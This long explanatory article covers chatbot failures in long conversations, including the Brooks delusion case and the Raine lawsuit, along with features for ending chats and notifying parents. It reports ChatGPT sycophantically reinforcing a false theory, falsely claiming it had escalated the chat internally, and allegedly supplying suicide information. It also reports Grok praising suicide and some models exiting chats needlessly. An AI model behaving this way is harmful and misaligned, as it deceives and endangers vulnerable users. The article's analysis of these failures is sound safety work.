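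By then ChatGPT had helped Brooks write warnings to bodies including the US National Security Agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, and had suggested that he call himself an "independent security researcher" on LinkedIn. When nobody answered the warnings, it told him that at least one security agency was probably watching him.

Brooks escaped by describing the discoveries to a different chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that they were real at "extremely low (approaching 0%)". Gemini may have been a better model for this purpose. It also had the advantage, as any chatbot would have had in a new session, of reading a summary of the claims without three weeks of its own earlier agreement in the conversation. One case is not enough to tell how much each factor contributed.

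Brooks then confronted ChatGPT. It defended the theory at first, but after a long exchange it admitted that it had reinforced a false story. He asked it to report itself to OpenAI, and it said it would escalate the conversation "internally right now". In another chat, it claimed that his expressions of distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had also triggered one manually. When he demanded proof, it said staff would review the session as a "high-severity incident".

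ChatGPT could not do any of this, as OpenAI later confirmed. Adler, who had worked at the company for four years, told Nolan that the messages were so convincing that he wondered whether ChatGPT had gained the ability since he left. A user without that background had little chance of recognizing that they were false. A false report of escalation can do more harm than a plain refusal, because someone who believes help is coming may stop looking for it.

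Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, described the psychological effect on him and offered full transcripts. It took several emails to reach a person. Some replies were of no use, such as the advice Landymore mentions in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* on how to change the name that ChatGPT used for him. One support agent did recognise the problem, and wrote that his experience revealed "a critical failure in the safeguards". But Adler found no sign that support had passed the case to the Trust & Safety team, which handles dangerous use of the product.

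Adler also tested whether software could have caught the problem. OpenAI and MIT researchers had developed and published classifiers that measure how a chatbot affects its users emotionally. Adler ran them on one of Brooks's chats, which contained more than 200 messages from ChatGPT. The classifiers marked 90.9% of those messages as affirming that Brooks was unique, 85.9% as showing unwavering agreement and 83.2% as over-validating him.

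These figures describe one chat, and Adler notes that the rate varied between chats. He ran the classifiers months later, so the figures do not show that OpenAI received a warning at the time. They also do not show how often the same classifiers would flag an ordinary friendly chat, which a company would need to know before acting on their results. Still, even a crude rule, such as sending a chat to a reviewer when most of its messages score high on several of these measures, would have flagged this one.

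OpenAI told Nolan that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. After Brooks sued, a spokesperson told Canadian Lawyer (*Ontario recruiter sues OpenAI*) that the situation was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that the company was reviewing the filings. In February 2026, a San Francisco court listed his case with others against the company in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026).

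### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. By the end of the year he was telling it about his anxiety and thoughts of suicide. After his death, his parents found the chats on his devices. They sued OpenAI on August 26, 2025.

The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025) alleges that ChatGPT often suggested that Adam Raine seek help but then continued the conversation. It allegedly gave him information about suicide methods and discouraged him from confiding in his mother. The complaint says ChatGPT once refused a request and offered crisis resources, but dropped the refusal after he gave a one-line explanation. It also says that he told ChatGPT about several suicide attempts, but ChatGPT never ended a session and nobody at OpenAI contacted his family or emergency services.

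According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. But the last photograph he sent, which showed preparations for his death, scored 0%, probably because the system scored it without considering the months of messages that made its meaning clear.

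A company can learn more from a user's total number of high scores than from any single score. Suppose a harmless message has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring above 90%, and a user sends 5,000 messages. Chance alone would produce about five such scores, so one of them means little, but twenty-three would be very hard to explain by chance. They could still have a harmless cause. A novelist writing about suicide might produce just as many, so a person would need to read some of the messages to tell the difference. A company that looks at each score separately and then discards it would miss the pattern that should prompt this review.

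The family's lawyers present the scores as a record of what OpenAI's systems detected in real time, but this is not settled. Outside developers can run text through the same moderation tool, so the scores alone do not show that anyone at OpenAI saw a flag while Adam was alive.

The main dispute is over the cause of Adam's death. In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused it and blamed his misuse of the product. The company said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts long before he used it. The family's lawyer, Eli Wade-Scott, told PolitiFact that shifting liability in this way was disingenuous, and pointed to ChatGPT's offer to write a suicide note.

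The two sides agree on some of the facts. The complaint itself describes repeated suggestions to seek help, and it quotes Adam as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Neither fact answers the complaint's central charge that ChatGPT gave harmful help in the same conversations as those suggestions. A count of referrals shows that one safeguard worked many times, but not what ChatGPT wrote after each referral.

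The plaintiffs in both lawsuits argue that OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, because ChatGPT already blocks requests for copyrighted text. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* quotes this argument from the Raine complaint. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because when ChatGPT refuses to reproduce a book, the user can go on chatting. A request for a book is also much easier to recognise than a delusion that develops over three weeks. The argument is stronger in Adam's case, where many individual messages were explicit enough to flag.

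### OpenAI's admission about long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). It acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that breaks its own rules.

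OpenAI also reported that its classifiers sometimes failed to block content because they underestimated its severity. It described a weakness similar to the one in Brooks's case. If a user said excitedly that two nights without sleep had made him feel invincible, ChatGPT might treat this as play and encourage it. The company was working on an update that would make the model explain the danger and recommend rest.

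The statement also helps explain why the flags in Adam's chats led to so little action. OpenAI said it sent conversations to human reviewers when users planned to harm others. For users at risk of harming themselves, it described supportive replies, blocked content and referrals to helplines, all inside the product. It was still considering ways to reach a trusted contact, and announced parental controls that came later.

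OpenAI did not explain why safety training would weaken as a conversation gets longer. Three mechanisms could each contribute, and none requires a change in the model's weights.

**The model's earlier replies are part of its input.** A language model estimates which words are likely to come next, given all the text before them. If that text contains 40 assistant replies that treat a theory as a breakthrough, a 41st is a natural continuation. The blind spot that *Self-Correction Bench* measured would make this worse.

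**Early instructions lose influence.** A 500-word system prompt makes up half of a 1,000-word session but only 0.5% of a 100,000-word one. These shares are only a rough guide to influence, because models do not weigh all words equally, but everything the model reads later competes with the instructions. A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, so in a very long exchange the product has to drop or shorten some of it, which may include the first signs of trouble.

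ChatGPT's agreement compounded because each reply shaped Brooks's next question as well as its own next answer. Brooks adopted the name that ChatGPT had given his theory, brought ChatGPT results that it had helped produce, and asked questions that took the theory for granted. ChatGPT's memory feature could carry some of this into new chats. OpenAI wrote in May that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

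If a chatbot had a 10% chance of challenging the user at each reality check, independent of its earlier replies, the chance of it giving 50 reassurances in a row would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. So if Brooks's complaint is accurate, either ChatGPT was very unlikely to challenge him from the start, or each reassurance made the next one more likely.

Now imagine a bag with nine tickets marked "agree" and one marked "challenge". The chatbot draws a ticket, acts on it, and puts it back with another of the same kind. The first draw still has a 10% chance of producing a challenge. But the chance of 50 agreements in a row is now

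9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12 × … × 58/59 = 9/59

or about 15%, some 30 times higher than before. The timing of a correction matters as well. If the first draw is a challenge, the chance that the second is one too is 2 in 11. If the first challenge comes after 50 agreements, the chance that another follows is only 2 in 61.

Unlike the bag of tickets in the example, a real model can change course at once when a user objects sharply. But the example fits what happened when Brooks finally confronted ChatGPT, which first defended the theory and gave way only after a long argument. The example also suggests that a company gains more by intervening early in a conversation than by making the model slightly more willing to disagree throughout.

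A model's responses can become safer as a conversation continues, as in a case Nolan describes. Alex Taylor, a man with serious mental illness, came to believe that OpenAI had killed a conscious being inside ChatGPT. On April 25, 2025, he told the chatbot that he planned violence and wanted the police to shoot him. Its first replies appeared to encourage him, but then its safety filters activated and it urged him to seek help. Police shot him dead that day after he reportedly charged at them with a knife.

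### Controlled tests of multi-turn decline

Individual cases cannot show how much of a failure comes from the conversation and how much from the model or the user. Laban and colleagues tested this directly in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (May 2025). They split complete instructions for six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summaries, into pieces. The model received the whole instruction at once in one condition and one piece per turn from a simulated user in another. They ran more than 200,000 such conversations with 15 models.

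Scores were on average 39% lower when the instructions arrived in pieces over several messages. When the researchers gave a model all the pieces in a single message, it did about 95% as well as with the original instructions, so the drop came from spreading the pieces over a conversation rather than from splitting up the instructions.

Most of the loss was in consistency. The researchers ran each task several times and compared each model's better attempts with its worse ones. Scores on the better attempts fell by only about 15%, but the gap between better and worse more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early, and then built on that answer after later messages had shown it to be wrong. Models trained to reason at length declined about as much as the others.

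This is good evidence for the first mechanism, because the model's own premature answer caused much of the decline. It is weaker evidence about the cases of Brooks and Raine, because the study's conversations lasted a few turns rather than weeks and the tasks had correct answers. The simulated user also added information without ever objecting to a mistake, whereas Brooks objected constantly. The study shows that decline can begin well before a conversation becomes long, so a turn limit would not prevent it.

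The 2026 experiment with strict writing rules showed that the strongest models now make much better use of corrections, but every correction in that experiment was right. A deluded user sends messages that are confident, detailed and sincere, but wrong.

Researchers outside the companies cannot see most real conversations of that kind, so they simulate them. 404 Media describes a study in which several chatbots answered a fictional delusional user called Lee. xAI's Grok and Google's Gemini performed worst. When Lee raised the idea of suicide, Grok responded with praise and encouragement. When Lee asked for help with a letter explaining the conversations to his family, Gemini treated his relatives as a threat. Product changes can reverse such a ranking within a few months, and Gemini had previously helped Brooks. But since some models did better than others with the same user, the failure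 is avoidable, and training makes a difference.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 gave at least 25% fewer poor responses in mental health emergencies than GPT-4o, but it did not give a starting rate. If GPT-4o had failed in 8 of every 100 such conversations, a 25% reduction would leave 6 failures. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish analyses that reflect well on them, which is a reason for caution about any figure they choose to release.

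Adler's proposals for ChatGPT included better staffing of support teams and prompts that encourage users to end long sessions and start new ones. A new session removes the model's earlier agreement with the user, which may be what helped Brooks when he turned to Gemini, but it can also remove warning signs. OpenAI was working to make its models respond appropriately in a new chat when a user had expressed suicidal intent in an earlier one. A product that does both has to discard what the model told the user while keeping what the user disclosed, and the two are hard to separate in a conversation like Adam's or Brooks's.

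## Ending the conversation, from August 2025

In August 2025, eleven days before Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, Anthropic announced that two of its models could end conversations themselves. *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset* (2025) describes the ability as meant for extreme cases in which a user persists with abuse or harmful requests. The main reason was the possible welfare of the model. Anthropic was highly uncertain whether Claude has moral status, meaning whether its treatment matters for its own sake, and saw the feature as an easy precaution in case it does. The company also considered the feature relevant to safeguards.

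Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic examined the model's self-reported preferences and behaviour. The model showed a strong preference against harmful tasks, such as producing sexual content involving minors or helping with terrorism. With real users who sought harmful content, it showed what Anthropic called "apparent distress". In simulated conversations it could leave, it tended to end the harmful ones. These behaviours appeared mostly when users persisted after the model had repeatedly refused and tried to redirect them. A model can write distressed text without feeling anything, so these results do not settle whether the model has welfare.

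### How Claude closes a chat

Claude receives a description of a tool for ending the conversation, and software closes the chat when Claude calls it. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) lists the instructions that came with the tool. Claude may use it only as a last resort, after many attempts to redirect the conversation, and must first give the user an explicit warning. It may also end a chat at the user's request, once the user has confirmed that they understand the ending is permanent. It must not use the tool if the user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or someone else.

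After Claude ends a chat, the user cannot send any more messages in it. Their other conversations stay open, and they can start a new one immediately. They can also edit and retry an earlier message, which creates a new branch of the closed conversation. Anthropic kept this option so that users would not lose important long conversations. In The Decoder's *Claude models can now end conversations with abusive users*, a reporter tried to provoke the model into ending a chat, but it kept responding. One attempt is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Anthropic's expectation that most users would never notice the feature.

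In October 2026, Anthropic announced a policy on abusive behaviour towards its models, in force from November 12 (*2026 Usage Policy update*, 2026). The company told CBS News that the policy covers only extreme, repeated cruelty "with no discernible purpose" (*Anthropic bars "abusive or cruel" behavior toward its Claude AI model*, 2026). According to Sood's *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude* (2026), Anthropic enforces the policy mainly by ending the conversation, and the policy does not explicitly mention account bans.

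The ability has apparently lasted longer than the two models that first had it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic to Prohibit Sustained, Needless Abuse of AI Models Nov. 12* (2026) reports that Claude may end extreme conversations on Claude.ai and in Claude Code, a product for programmers, where doing so could also interrupt unfinished work. Goa (2026) writes in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* that Anthropic has published no figures on how often Claude does this.

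### Leaving the decision to the model

Ensign and colleagues studied how models use an option to exit a conversation. They took real conversations between users and ChatGPT models and had three open models answer each user message in turn. The models left between 0.28% and 32% of conversations, depending on the model and the kind of exit. However, other models had written the earlier replies in these transcripts, and that alone could raise the exit rate up to fourfold. After allowing for this and for false positives, the researchers estimated a real rate of between 0.06% and 7%. Because the rate varies so widely, a company that adds an exit cannot assume that its model will rarely use it.

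The researchers gave the model three ways to leave a conversation: calling a tool, writing a particular phrase, or answering a separate question at each turn about whether it wanted to leave. A model can overlook the tool or the phrase in a long conversation, when it may need them most. Asking at every turn avoids this problem but requires much more computation, and the researchers put its false positives at 22%.

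Some exits were unhelpful. In one case, a user correctly pointed out a mistake by Qwen, an open model from Alibaba. The model recognised the mistake but left the conversation instead of using the correction. Models also left some harmless role-playing games. Bing's chatbot had a similar problem in 2023. Its instructions were to end tense or confrontational conversations, and users complained that it did so too often.

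The same study gives some support to Anthropic's claim about safeguards. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safety training. In tests on two small Qwen models, jailbreaks reduced refusals but tended to increase exits. With some jailbreaks, the models exited without refusing in as many as 34% of cases, compared with 0% to 2% without a jailbreak. Exits might therefore stop some harmful conversations when refusal fails. The 34% is an approximation, because the researchers measured refusals and exits separately and multiplied the rates. They also used single requests, so the result may not hold for a safeguard that weakens over weeks.

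A model that treats a user's delusion as true can't be relied on to end the conversation when it should. The model that kept reassuring Allan Brooks probably wouldn't have ended the chat even if it had a tool for doing so.

A separate classifier, or a second model that reads the transcript, avoids part of this problem because it did not write the earlier replies. Models left more often when the transcript came from another model, which suggests that an outside model might intervene more readily. But Ensign and colleagues could not explain the effect, and a model that leaves more often may also leave harmless conversations more often.

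### OpenAI's plan for violent chats

On October 30, 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end some chats automatically. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that ChatGPT can end a chat when it shows signs that someone is fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person. If ChatGPT ends several chats for this reason, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. The measure applies to all users, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

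OpenAI said it was working with experts in mental health and violence prevention on automated ways to intervene earlier. It did not define the warning signs, and acknowledged that it was still working out how to recognise them reliably. A crime novelist, a frightened victim and a person planning an attack may all return to the same violent subject for weeks. The pause makes mistakes more serious, because a classifier that misclassifies the novelist's first chat is likely to misclassify the next one for the same reason. Several endings are therefore weaker evidence than several independent warnings.

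Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that the new safeguards were due to start rolling out within a few weeks. OpenAI gave no separate date for ending chats, so the announcement does not show that the feature is in use. On November 16, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced other measures that "interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help", but those concern a different kind of harm.

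OpenAI promised a first safety report for early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. It has not committed to including the number of chats that ChatGPT ends, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. To judge the feature, outsiders would need to know that number, how many of the endings were mistaken, and what users did next.

The two companies' rules differ when a user threatens someone else. Claude must stay in the conversation if the danger may be imminent, while ChatGPT will be able to leave once a user appears fixated on violence. A model that stays has a chance to calm the user down, but it could also encourage the user or help with a plan, which leaving would prevent. Ending Alex Taylor's last conversation with ChatGPT early would have prevented both the chatbot's apparent encouragement and its later advice to seek help.

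Neither rule would have covered the two best-documented failures of 2025. Brooks was neither abusive nor violent. Adam Raine was a danger to himself, so Anthropic's rule would have kept the model in the conversation, and OpenAI's trigger concerns harm to other people. The companies have let chatbots end conversations mainly to deal with hostile or dangerous users, but in both cases the chatbot's own replies were a large part of the problem.

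### What remains after a chat ends

The technical argument for ending a chat is that it removes the text that keeps a failure going. How much text this removes depends on what the user does next.

| What the user does | What the model reads from the old chat |
|---|---|
| Takes a break and returns to the same chat | The whole conversation, as far as the model's limit allows |
| Edits an earlier message in a chat that Claude closed | Everything before that message |
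| Opens a new chat with memory on | Whatever the memory feature saved |
| Opens a new chat with memory off | Nothing, unless the user pastes it in |

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that ChatGPT encourages users to take a break during very long sessions. A break may give someone time to sleep or speak to a friend, which could matter a great deal to someone spending 14 hours a day on a conversation. But a break doesn't change the transcript, so if the user returns to the same chat, the model continues from where it stopped.

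Claude's editing option leaves nearly all of the conversation in place. In the earlier example of a bag of tickets, the chance that a chatbot challenges the user falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 60 after 50 agreements. A new chat restores it to 1 in 10. If the user edits the most recent message, 49 agreements remain, and the chance is only 1 in 59. The option makes sense for a welfare measure, which has to stop one unpleasant exchange without destroying the user's work, but it does almost nothing to repair a conversation that has drifted over hundreds of messages.

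Memory falls between these two cases. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude's memory changed on July 10, 2026, from a daily summary to a set of separate entries that the model reads and updates during conversations. If one of those entries describes the user as the discoverer of a new branch of mathematics, the next chat may start with that claim in its context. In the ticket example, a memory that counted as much as ten agreements would cut the chance of a challenge in a new chat from 1 in 10 to 1 in 20. With separate entries, though, a user or company could delete a false one and keep the rest.

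Some information should carry over after a chat ends. Under OpenAI's October plan, ChatGPT will share potentially dangerous information more cautiously when a user's recent chats contain warning signs of violence, and an account pause depends on how many earlier chats were ended. Closing a chat therefore need not erase a dangerous user's history. For someone like Brooks, a useful design would keep the fact that he had asked about mania but drop the model's own claims, such as ChatGPT's assurance that he was well.

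A determined user can get around any of these measures. Opening a new chat takes seconds, and the user can paste in a summary to continue the old conversation. But the summary may itself help the user, as it may have when Brooks turned to Gemini. An account pause is harder to evade within one product, but it also blocks every harmless use of that product, and the user can still switch to a rival chatbot.

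### Cutting off a person in distress

The main objection to ending chats is that it may hurt the people who most need help. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (Ni and Yang, 2025) describes a user who reported "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until an automated safety warning interrupted the conversation, leaving the user feeling distressed and isolated. Ni and Yang call this abrupt refusal secondary harm, meaning psychological harm caused by the safety measure itself.

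Ni and Yang compare a sudden cut-off to a therapist ending treatment without any transition, which professional ethics treats as abandoning the patient and forbids. They accept that a chatbot is not a therapist, since it has no professional accountability and the user has given no informed consent. But they argue that a user may still have disclosed painful things to the chatbot and come to trust it, so a sudden cut-off could feel like rejection and discourage the person from seeking help elsewhere. Their evidence is an anonymous post, users' descriptions from earlier research and the comparison with therapy. They did not measure outcomes, and they present their proposal as a hypothesis for others to test.

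The hypothesis is worth taking seriously, partly because someone in crisis will not necessarily turn to a human if the chat closes. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who had used chatbots during a mental health crisis, 26% of survey respondents said they had not wanted to burden another person. One wrote that ChatGPT "took the least amount of effort", even though text lines with human staff are open at all hours. *DIAL* (2025), a study of simulated users for testing chatbots, counts a "premature wrap-up" as a cause of distress, for example when a chatbot ends a session just after someone has shared something sensitive. This shows that developers see a problem, but not how much harm it does.

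Anthropic's exception for people at risk is meant to stop the model from ending a conversation with someone in crisis, but it works only if the model recognises the risk. Someone in crisis may insult the chatbot, and the model may detect the abuse more easily than the despair. Ni and Yang cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users express suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million weekly users, that is about 1.05 million people. If a chatbot with that many users mistakenly cut off one in 10,000 of these people each week, about 105 would be affected.

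Supporters of ending conversations can reply that an open chat is not necessarily safe, citing the Raine family's allegations, and that a user who loses one chat can immediately open another. But the easier it is to return, the less ending a chat protects anyone from a model that also behaves badly in the new one.

A less abrupt ending might reduce the conflict. Ni and Yang propose that a chatbot should explain its limits before a crisis, acknowledge the user's distress, describe the rule that now applies in plain words, and offer at least two safe options, such as drafting a message to a friend or planning a call to a helpline. It should also say that the limit comes from its design and is not the user's fault. They point out that a clinician who restricts a patient's choices in an emergency has not abandoned the patient, because the clinician stays involved.

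This procedure requires several more turns from a model that may already be failing. Some of the suggested lines also validate the user's feelings, which is reasonable for grief but risky if the user believes the police are following him. A company could reduce that risk by having a fresh session or a fixed script deliver the closing messages. No published trial has tested either version.

OpenAI has mostly tried to make its models handle such conversations better. In October 2025 it retrained ChatGPT with advice from more than 170 mental health experts to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards care. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that this reduced responses that fell short of OpenAI's standards by 65% to 80%. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a further update in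 May 2026, intended to help ChatGPT notice risk that emerges gradually.

Newer models still differ greatly in what they do when a suicidal user turns down help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots, run in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then declined each suggestion of outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help, nearly always in its first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it at the first refusal, continuing through an average of 0.01 refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash continued through an average of 9.94. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped recommending help after fewer refusals.

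The four Claude models stayed in the conversation after a refusal and asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply, but rarely mentioned outside help again. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its recommendation to seek help, but asked about safety in only 0.7% of replies once the user had changed the subject. Across the 17 chatbots, those that stopped recommending help sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. A chatbot's support is a poor substitute for outside help if the conversation later goes wrong, and it may make the eventual end of the conversation more painful.

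The test used the models without the consumer apps' instructions and safety layers, and its scripted user never explained a refusal or changed their mind. It could not measure whether persistence helps a real person. Repeating a phone number may achieve little, and Nepal and colleagues suggest borrowing from suicide-prevention training for laypeople, which teaches them to find out what is keeping someone from seeking help. Of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to get outside help, only 173 asked what was keeping the user from seeking it.

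## Crisis lines, parents and trusted contacts, from August 2025

A helpline number helps only if the user contacts the helpline. On the day Adam Raine's parents sued, OpenAI announced that it was also looking for ways to connect users in danger with people they knew. Over the following year, it introduced notifications to parents and, for adult users, to a contact the user had chosen in advance.

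### From a supportive reply to an emergency call

The mildest response is the chatbot's own reply. Since early 2023, OpenAI has trained its models to refuse to give instructions for self-harm and to answer with empathy. By October 2025, it also used a router to send parts of a conversation to a different model when a user showed signs of acute distress, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025).

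If a user expresses suicidal intent, ChatGPT refers them to a helpline: 988 in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and the directory findahelpline.com elsewhere. In August 2025 the model was trained to make this referral itself, so the referral depended on the same model whose safeguards can weaken in a long chat.

OpenAI also planned one-click access to emergency services and was considering one-click messages or calls to friends and relatives. Its April and May 2026 descriptions of ChatGPT's safeguards mention crisis resources and advice to seek emergency help, but no one-click button.

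The later steps tell someone else about the user, and the company takes more of the decision out of the user's hands.

| Step | Who decides | What leaves the chat | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive reply | The model | Nothing | Immediately |
| Helpline referral | The model offers it; the user decides whether to call | Whatever the user tells the helpline | The number appears at once |
| One-click emergency contact (planned in August 2025) | The user | Whatever the user tells the service | Depends on the user |
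| Notice to a parent | A classifier, then trained reviewers | The kind of concern and links to support, but no transcript | Target of one hour |
| Notice to an adult's trusted contact | A classifier, then trained reviewers | The general reason, but no transcript | Target of under one hour for the review |
| Emergency services for a teenager | OpenAI, if harm is imminent and it cannot reach a parent | The information responders need | No published target |
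| Emergency services for an adult | The user, or someone who knows of the danger | Whatever the caller knows | Depends on the caller |

### Self-harm and the police

In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing privacy because people's conversations with ChatGPT are so personal. But it reserved the right to report users who posed an imminent threat to others.

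The distinction has some logic. When a user threatens someone else, secrecy protects the user but can leave the other person in danger. A suicidal user is both the person in danger and the one whose privacy would be breached. Fear of a police visit could also stop people from disclosing anything, and armed police can make a crisis worse, as the death of Alex Taylor showed, although he had also said he planned violence.

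OpenAI soon made an exception for minors. In September its chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that the company's principles of safety, freedom and privacy were in conflict. If a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, he wrote, OpenAI would try to contact the user's parents and, if it could not reach them, would contact the authorities in case of imminent harm. Fox Business quoted this commitment in *OpenAI announces measures to protect teens using ChatGPT*. Two weeks later the company was still working out when and how it would do so.

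OpenAI has announced no comparable change for adults. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes reports to the police when there is an imminent and credible risk to others. It says ChatGPT directs users at risk of self-harm to crisis resources and, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help. The company's terms for trusted contacts allow it to share related information with authorities where necessary for safety, but that permission does not commit it to calling anyone.

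### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often signs of serious distress appear in ChatGPT.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The company wrote detailed definitions of each problem, had outside mental health experts review them, and used its detection systems to look for matching conversations. The categories overlap, so the rows should not be added together. In the first row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs, while the figure for messages also includes implicit ones.

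OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change these numbers a great deal. Let *p* be the true share of users with a given sign, *s* the share of them that the system detects, and *f* the share of other users it flags by mistake. The share it flags is then

*m* = *sp* + *f*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates for the estimates, so they are best read as a rough indication of scale. If the system flags 0.15% of users, detects 80% of real cases and never flags anyone by mistake, the true share is about 0.19%. If it also wrongly flags one user in 1,000, the true share is about 0.06%, a third as large.

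ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by September 2026. If 0.15% of them still showed signs of suicidal planning, that would be 1.5 million people a week, or about 8,900 an hour. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each case could handle 12 an hour, so the company would need more than 740 reviewers on duty at any time to read every case. OpenAI, which describes its review team as small, can reduce the work by reviewing only the most serious cases among users who have someone to notify, but with a strict threshold, some people in danger will not trigger a notice.

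Most users in distress therefore get only the chatbot's reply and a referral. OpenAI's automated tests rated the October 2025 model's behaviour compliant in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because models were likely to fail on them, so the remaining 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. Clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the October model than from GPT-4o. They agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of ratings across the mental health tests, so experts often disagree about what a good reply is.

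These scores measure whether a reply met the company's standards. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for how many users then called a helpline.

### Notices to parents

Parental controls became available to all ChatGPT users on September 29, 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), the companion chatbot company Character.AI had introduced similar controls that March.

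OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) explains how the company alerts parents. Either the parent or the teenager invites the other to link their accounts, and the other has to accept. If software then detects possible signs that the teenager is thinking about self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If they find signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parent has opted out. The company acknowledged that it would sometimes raise a false alarm, but considered that better than staying silent.

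Parents cannot read the conversations. According to OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, each teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time, and either the teenager or the adult can end the link. If the teenager ends it, OpenAI tells the parent.

In July 2026 OpenAI added a notice for another danger, violence. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*, reports that the company would tell parents with linked accounts when their child had broken its rules on violence. According to the help page, OpenAI sends the notice only when it has banned the teenager's account over conversations about acts of violence. The parent learns what kind of activity OpenAI detected and what it did to the account. Without the notice, a parent could remain unaware of the danger after a ban while the teenager moved to another chatbot.

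On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and study features that it turns on for accounts it knows or suspects belong to people aged 13 to 17. It also promised notices about eating disorders and began sending them on September 10.

### Tests of ChatGPT for Teens

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that rates technology for families, had advised OpenAI on the original parental controls. It tested the new version and found serious gaps. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* rated the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. Dupré (2026) covered it on October 7 in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*.

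To find out what triggers a notice, testers created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent account, and posed as four teenagers in crisis. One asked for a plan to end her life, another asked how to cut herself more deeply, and two described eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and no parent account received a notice even though the disclosures were explicit from the first few exchanges.

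Before publication, OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must have been linked for about three hours before a parent can receive notices, and then added this to a help page. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time than that and some for longer, so the delay explains part of the result. The delay is also dangerous, since a worried parent may link the accounts on the evening a crisis begins.

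Four notices did arrive on two older accounts that testers had used for weeks.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts in total | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists had judged in advance to need a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Notices to the parent | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

Common Sense Media concluded that notices seem to depend on a history of worrying conversations rather than on how serious a single disclosure is. The evidence is thin. After the launch, the older account produced two notices from 251 serious prompts, or about one in 125. If every such prompt had that chance regardless of the account's history, 120 prompts on the new accounts would produce no notice 38% of the time, and 400 prompts would produce none 4% of the time. The three-hour rule also affected some new accounts, and human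 reviewers may have recognised some of the scripted chats as tests.

The evidence that notices are rare is much stronger, whatever the cause. The notices also didn't include a time, so a parent could not tell whether the danger was a few minutes or several days old. Common Sense Media reports that some mental health apps designed for teenagers phoned a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure. Those apps have far fewer users and were built for this purpose, but they show that a fast response is possible.

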